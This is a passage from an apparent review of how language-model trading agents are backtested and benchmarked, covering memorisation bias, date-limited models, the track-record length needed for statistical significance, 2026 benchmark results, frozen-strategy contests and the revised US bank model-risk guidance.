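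Li, Kim and colleagues used the FINSABER framework to backtest language-model strategies over two decades and more than 100 securities. The advantages that earlier papers had reported for a few shares over short periods shrank considerably. Wang (2026) points out in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* that the models were trained on text about those years. But memory of that text should have raised the agents' returns, so it cannot explain their weak results. The earlier papers probably used favourable shares and dates.

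### Models trained only on older text

A conventional model released this year has only a few months of clean test data. Researchers can get decades of it by training a series of models, each on text published before a given date. A model trained on text up to the end of 2009 trades in 2010, the next model adds text from 2010 and trades in 2011, and so on. This is a walk-forward test in which the language model itself is retrained. Benhenda lists Time Machine GPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT as models of this kind, and Kelly and colleagues (2026) presented one with 4 billion parameters.

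Keeping the dates clean makes these models somewhat less capable. Much less digital text existed in 2009 than exists now, and every new date requires more training, so builders have good reason to keep the models small. Kelly and colleagues' model is less than a tenth the size of Llama 3.1 70B. A small model may misinterpret a complicated announcement that a larger one would interpret correctly.

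If a dated model earns less in a backtest than a large conventional one, the cause could therefore be that it understands text less well, rather than that it lacks memorized knowledge of later events. A fair comparison needs a second model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text but with later years included. Weaker comprehension may not matter for simple tasks. In the comparison that Roy and colleagues cite, dated models nearly matched the Sharpe ratio of a much larger model on financial news.

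A model trained only on text dated before a cut-off can still learn about later events. A web page dated 2012 may contain a correction from 2018, and the examples that teach a model to follow instructions may be more recent than the rest of its training data. A tester should therefore ask these models the same recall questions as any other model.

The Pitinf models' steady results call for particular caution. The models are commercial products from PiT-Inference, and the largest has more than 500 billion parameters. Benhenda's paper does not explain how the company gave a model of that size an effective cut-off of January 2020, or state whether Benhenda has a financial interest in the company. Pitinf-Small returned 25.1% and 24.8%, almost exactly what buying and holding returned, so a model that simply held all five shares would also have passed this test.

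### How long a track record has to be

Data from after the cut-off remove the leak from memory, but there are rarely enough of them. If monthly returns are independent and roughly normal, an annual Sharpe ratio $SR$ estimated over $T$ years has a standard error of about

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1 + SR^2/24}{T}}$$

For a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, similar to the stock market's, five years of returns give a standard error of 0.45, so the expected t-statistic is only 0.5 / 0.45 = 1.1. The expected t-statistic reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 after about 15 years, but the strategy then has only a 50% chance of passing, because half of all estimates fall below the average. An 80% chance requires about 31 years of returns.

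| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 1.96 | Years for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 31 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Short records are also unreliable for comparing strategies. A worthless strategy beats an independent one with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 about 36% of the time after one year, and about 21% of the time after five years.

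Measuring returns daily instead of monthly hardly improves the estimate of the average annual return. Its standard error is the annual volatility divided by $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of years, whether each year has 12 observations or 252. Daily data do improve the estimate of volatility, but that is usually not the quantity in doubt.

Making more independent bets shortens the time needed to detect skill. Suppose a model picks the right direction 52% of the time, with gains and losses of equal size. Each bet then earns an average of 0.04 times its standard deviation, so $N$ bets give an expected t-statistic of $0.04\sqrt{N}$, and the model needs about 2,400 bets to reach 1.96. That takes 24 years at 100 bets a year, but one year at 2,400. A fast trading strategy can therefore be tested much sooner than one that reallocates a pension fund every quarter.

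But by the formula used earlier for countries, a portfolio of 500 shares counts as only about 46 independent bets if every pair of shares has a correlation of 0.02. Adding more shares can never raise that number above 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 50. Hedging out market and industry movements reduces the correlation and so makes each month of results more informative.

Even 10,000 independent bets within one quarter would come from the same market regime, so a shortcut such as "buy technology shares" can pass a test on entirely new data.

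### Recent benchmarks of trading agents

Live tests of language-model agents began with small portfolios. In DeepFund, which Li, Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, models traded five securities on dates after their training cut-offs. Even leading models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost money. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that testing after the cut-off leaves a shorter test period with every new model, and that models of different ages cannot be tested on the same dates. Wang adds that nobody can repeat a live test.

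Three benchmarks from 2026 try to be more rigorous:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | China's CSI 300 index | S&P 500 index | 56 large US companies |
| Test period | January 2024 to April 2026 | 2 March to 1 May 2026 | 2020, 2022, and January to November 2026 |
| Trading days | 548 | 44 | 253, 251 and 217 |
| Trading costs | 0.05% on purchases, 0.15% on sales | Half the gap between buying and selling prices | 0.05%, part of the overnight price gap, and market impact |
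| Factors removed | Market and nine styles | None | Market, size, growth and momentum |
| Guard against memory | Masked names and dates | All dates after the stated cut-offs | Masked and named runs, with 2026 at least partly after every cut-off |

Zhu and colleagues tested ten models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7, Doubao-Seed-2.0 and Step-3.5-Flash. Cai and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. Wang tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.5, and Llama 3.2 3B. The newest of these models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, are not flagship models, and none of the three benchmarks includes the flagship models released since the summer.

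On Chinese shares, five of the ten models beat the index, which returned 36.9%. Zhu and colleagues then divided the returns into a part that market and style factors explain and a remainder, which they call selection alpha. These are some of the results:

| Model | Total return, median run | Explained by factors | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +71.0% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +51.8% | −14.9% |
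| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +51.6% | +0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +61.9% | −38.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | +54.1% | −77.8% |

The last two columns are averages across runs, so they do not add up to the median. For GPT-5.5 they add up to 36.9%, compared with 61.3% for the median run. Compounding explains some of that gap, but the model's runs must also have differed a lot.

Selection alpha was negative for nine of the ten models, but without standard errors, readers cannot tell whether a selection alpha of −0.7% differs from zero. The worst results may partly reflect trading costs, because the four models at the bottom traded far more than most of the others. At an average cost of 0.1%, trading 100 times the portfolio's value in a year costs about 10% of the portfolio. Several of the researchers work for StepFun, which makes Step-3.5-Flash, but that model ranked only sixth by return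 and fifth by selection alpha.

The models' training data may cover most of the test period, so the results depend on how well the masking hides the companies' identities. When ten models tried to identify masked shares, the best model included the right company among its five guesses only 10.2% of the time.

Conventional models offer a cleaner test because they could not have remembered 2024. Zhu and colleagues also trained 18 of them on price and volume data up to 2022 and used 2023 for validation. The best returned 86.6% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.02, and a linear model returned 29.6%. To earn the best return, an investor would have had to pick that model from the 18 at the end of 2023. These figures also do not separate factor returns from stock selection.

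On US shares, Wang found no significant alpha in any of 91 runs. This is weak evidence about any single run, because about a year of daily returns gave a standard error of 7.2% a year, and a model would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha across all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. This interval may be too narrow, because Wang calculated it by resampling 18 combinations of model and period that come from only three stretches of market history.

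Individual trades provide a more precise test. Over the five days after each of 9,101 purchases and sales, the agents' choices earned 0.10% less than the index on average, with an interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. If five-day returns relative to the index have a standard deviation of 5%, the width of that interval implies about 2,500 independent decisions rather than 9,101, because many runs traded the same shares on the same days.

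Wang also replaced each share with a random one from the same sector on the same day. Choices made without skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the agents' choices ranked at the 54th. The agents did just as well when Wang removed their news headlines or gave them headlines about a different company. In 2026, none of the models averaged more than 8.1% in masked runs, while the index returned 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule returned 19.0%.

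Chance also affects rankings. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with just 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

Cai and colleagues reported better returns, but over just 44 days. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 13.7% after costs with daily trading, compared with 5.8% for an S&P 500 fund. Its Sharpe ratio of 4.32 has a standard error of about 2.4. GPT-5 did worst with daily trading, at 4.2%, but best when each model chose a portfolio once and held it for the same two months. All 90 of these held portfolios were chosen on the same date, so they amount to far fewer than 90 independent tests.

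When DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the shares, all five models that set the portfolio weights did worse on average than an equal split among the top-rated shares. When GPT-5 scored them, four of the five did better than an equal split. Cai and colleagues refined their prompts on data that overlapped with the test period, and they do not claim to have found alpha.

Even a test on new data can leak future information if it gets the time of day wrong. Wang tested a rule that buys after good earnings headlines and sells short after bad ones. Matching headlines to prices by date gave a profit of 0.32% per trade, because the test assumed trades at closing prices set before some of the headlines came out. With exact publication times and trades at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

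### Strategies that nobody could change

Trading platforms where users write strategies as computer code can run the unchanged code on later prices. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 strategies from one such platform, Quantopian, each with at least six months of later data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. Strategies whose authors had run more backtests fell further short of their backtest results.

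Noise in the later results explains only part of this. Over six months, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 1, knowing them all would have explained at most 1 / (1 + 2) = 33% of the variation in the later results. For that limit to be 2.5%, the standard deviation of the true ratios would have to be 0.23. So either the backtests contained little information about skill, or the strategies hardly differed in skill.

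In *Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification*, Guecioueur (2023) examined 12 contests on the platform Quantiacs. Contestants submitted code that traded 88 futures contracts, and nobody could change it during the live period of about three months. Everyone in a contest had the same data, and Quantiacs subtracted simulated trading costs. Across contests, the median Sharpe ratio ranged from 0.38 to 1.19 in the backtests and from −1.21 to 1.00 in the live periods, when it was positive in only a third of the contests.

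Three months is a very short test, so these results are weaker evidence of failure than they look. Even if the median strategy broke even in the long run, its result would be positive in four or fewer of 12 contests about 19% of the time. The contests therefore show that the typical strategy's backtest overstated its performance, but not that the strategy loses money in the long run.

Guecioueur also stresses that live results varied widely, and attributes much of the variation to investors interpreting the same data differently. In a typical contest, the Sharpe ratio at the 75th percentile of investors was 2 to 3 higher than at the 25th. However, a Sharpe ratio measured over three months has a standard error of 2, so independent strategies of equal skill would show a gap of about 2.7 by chance. Following the same investors over several contests gives better evidence of skill. Their live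 results improved with experience, and experienced investors also gained from newly added economic data that did not help beginners.

### What a live profit or loss can mean

Selection bias can return even when every strategy is frozen. On average, the best of 100 independent worthless strategies will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 after a year of live trading. Investors therefore need the results of every strategy that started, including those that closed.

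A strategy can also look better than it is because the test period was calm. For example, if a strategy earns a steady income but has a 10% chance of a disastrous year, independent of other years, it has a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of going five years without one.

Live losses are just as hard to interpret, because trading moves prices and can make even a genuine signal unprofitable. Wang estimates this effect as a stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's size as a fraction of average daily trading. Suppose a stock has a daily volatility of 2% and trades $1 billion a day. A $10,000 order then moves the price by 0.006%, and a $100 million order moves it by 0.63%. A signal worth 0.5% per trade would make money for the small investor and lose money for the large one. Other investors can also reduce a signal's profits when they discover it and trade on it, as they appear to have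 done with many published predictors.

Large orders can also create false profits. A fund that keeps buying a thinly traded share pushes up its price and records a gain on the shares it already holds, but selling them later pushes the price back down.

After some months of live trading, the researcher can rerun the backtest over the same months and compare its returns with the live account's. Both faced the same market, so most of the luck cancels out. If the difference in returns averages 4% a year with an annual volatility of 2%, its expected t-statistic is 2 after a single year. Such a gap points to trading costs or a leak in the backtest. If the returns agree, the model may still be following a shortcut, because the shortcut would earn the same in both.

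### What US bank supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026, three US federal agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that had covered banks' use of models since 2011. The new guidance is SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It covers validation, testing during development, and monitoring in use, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Validation includes checking whether a model is conceptually sound and analysing its outcomes, and the guidance also discusses validating models bought from vendors. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. It would normally cover a bank's boosted-tree model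 for forecasting returns, but not a trading agent built on a language model, because it excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use AI, including these excluded kinds.
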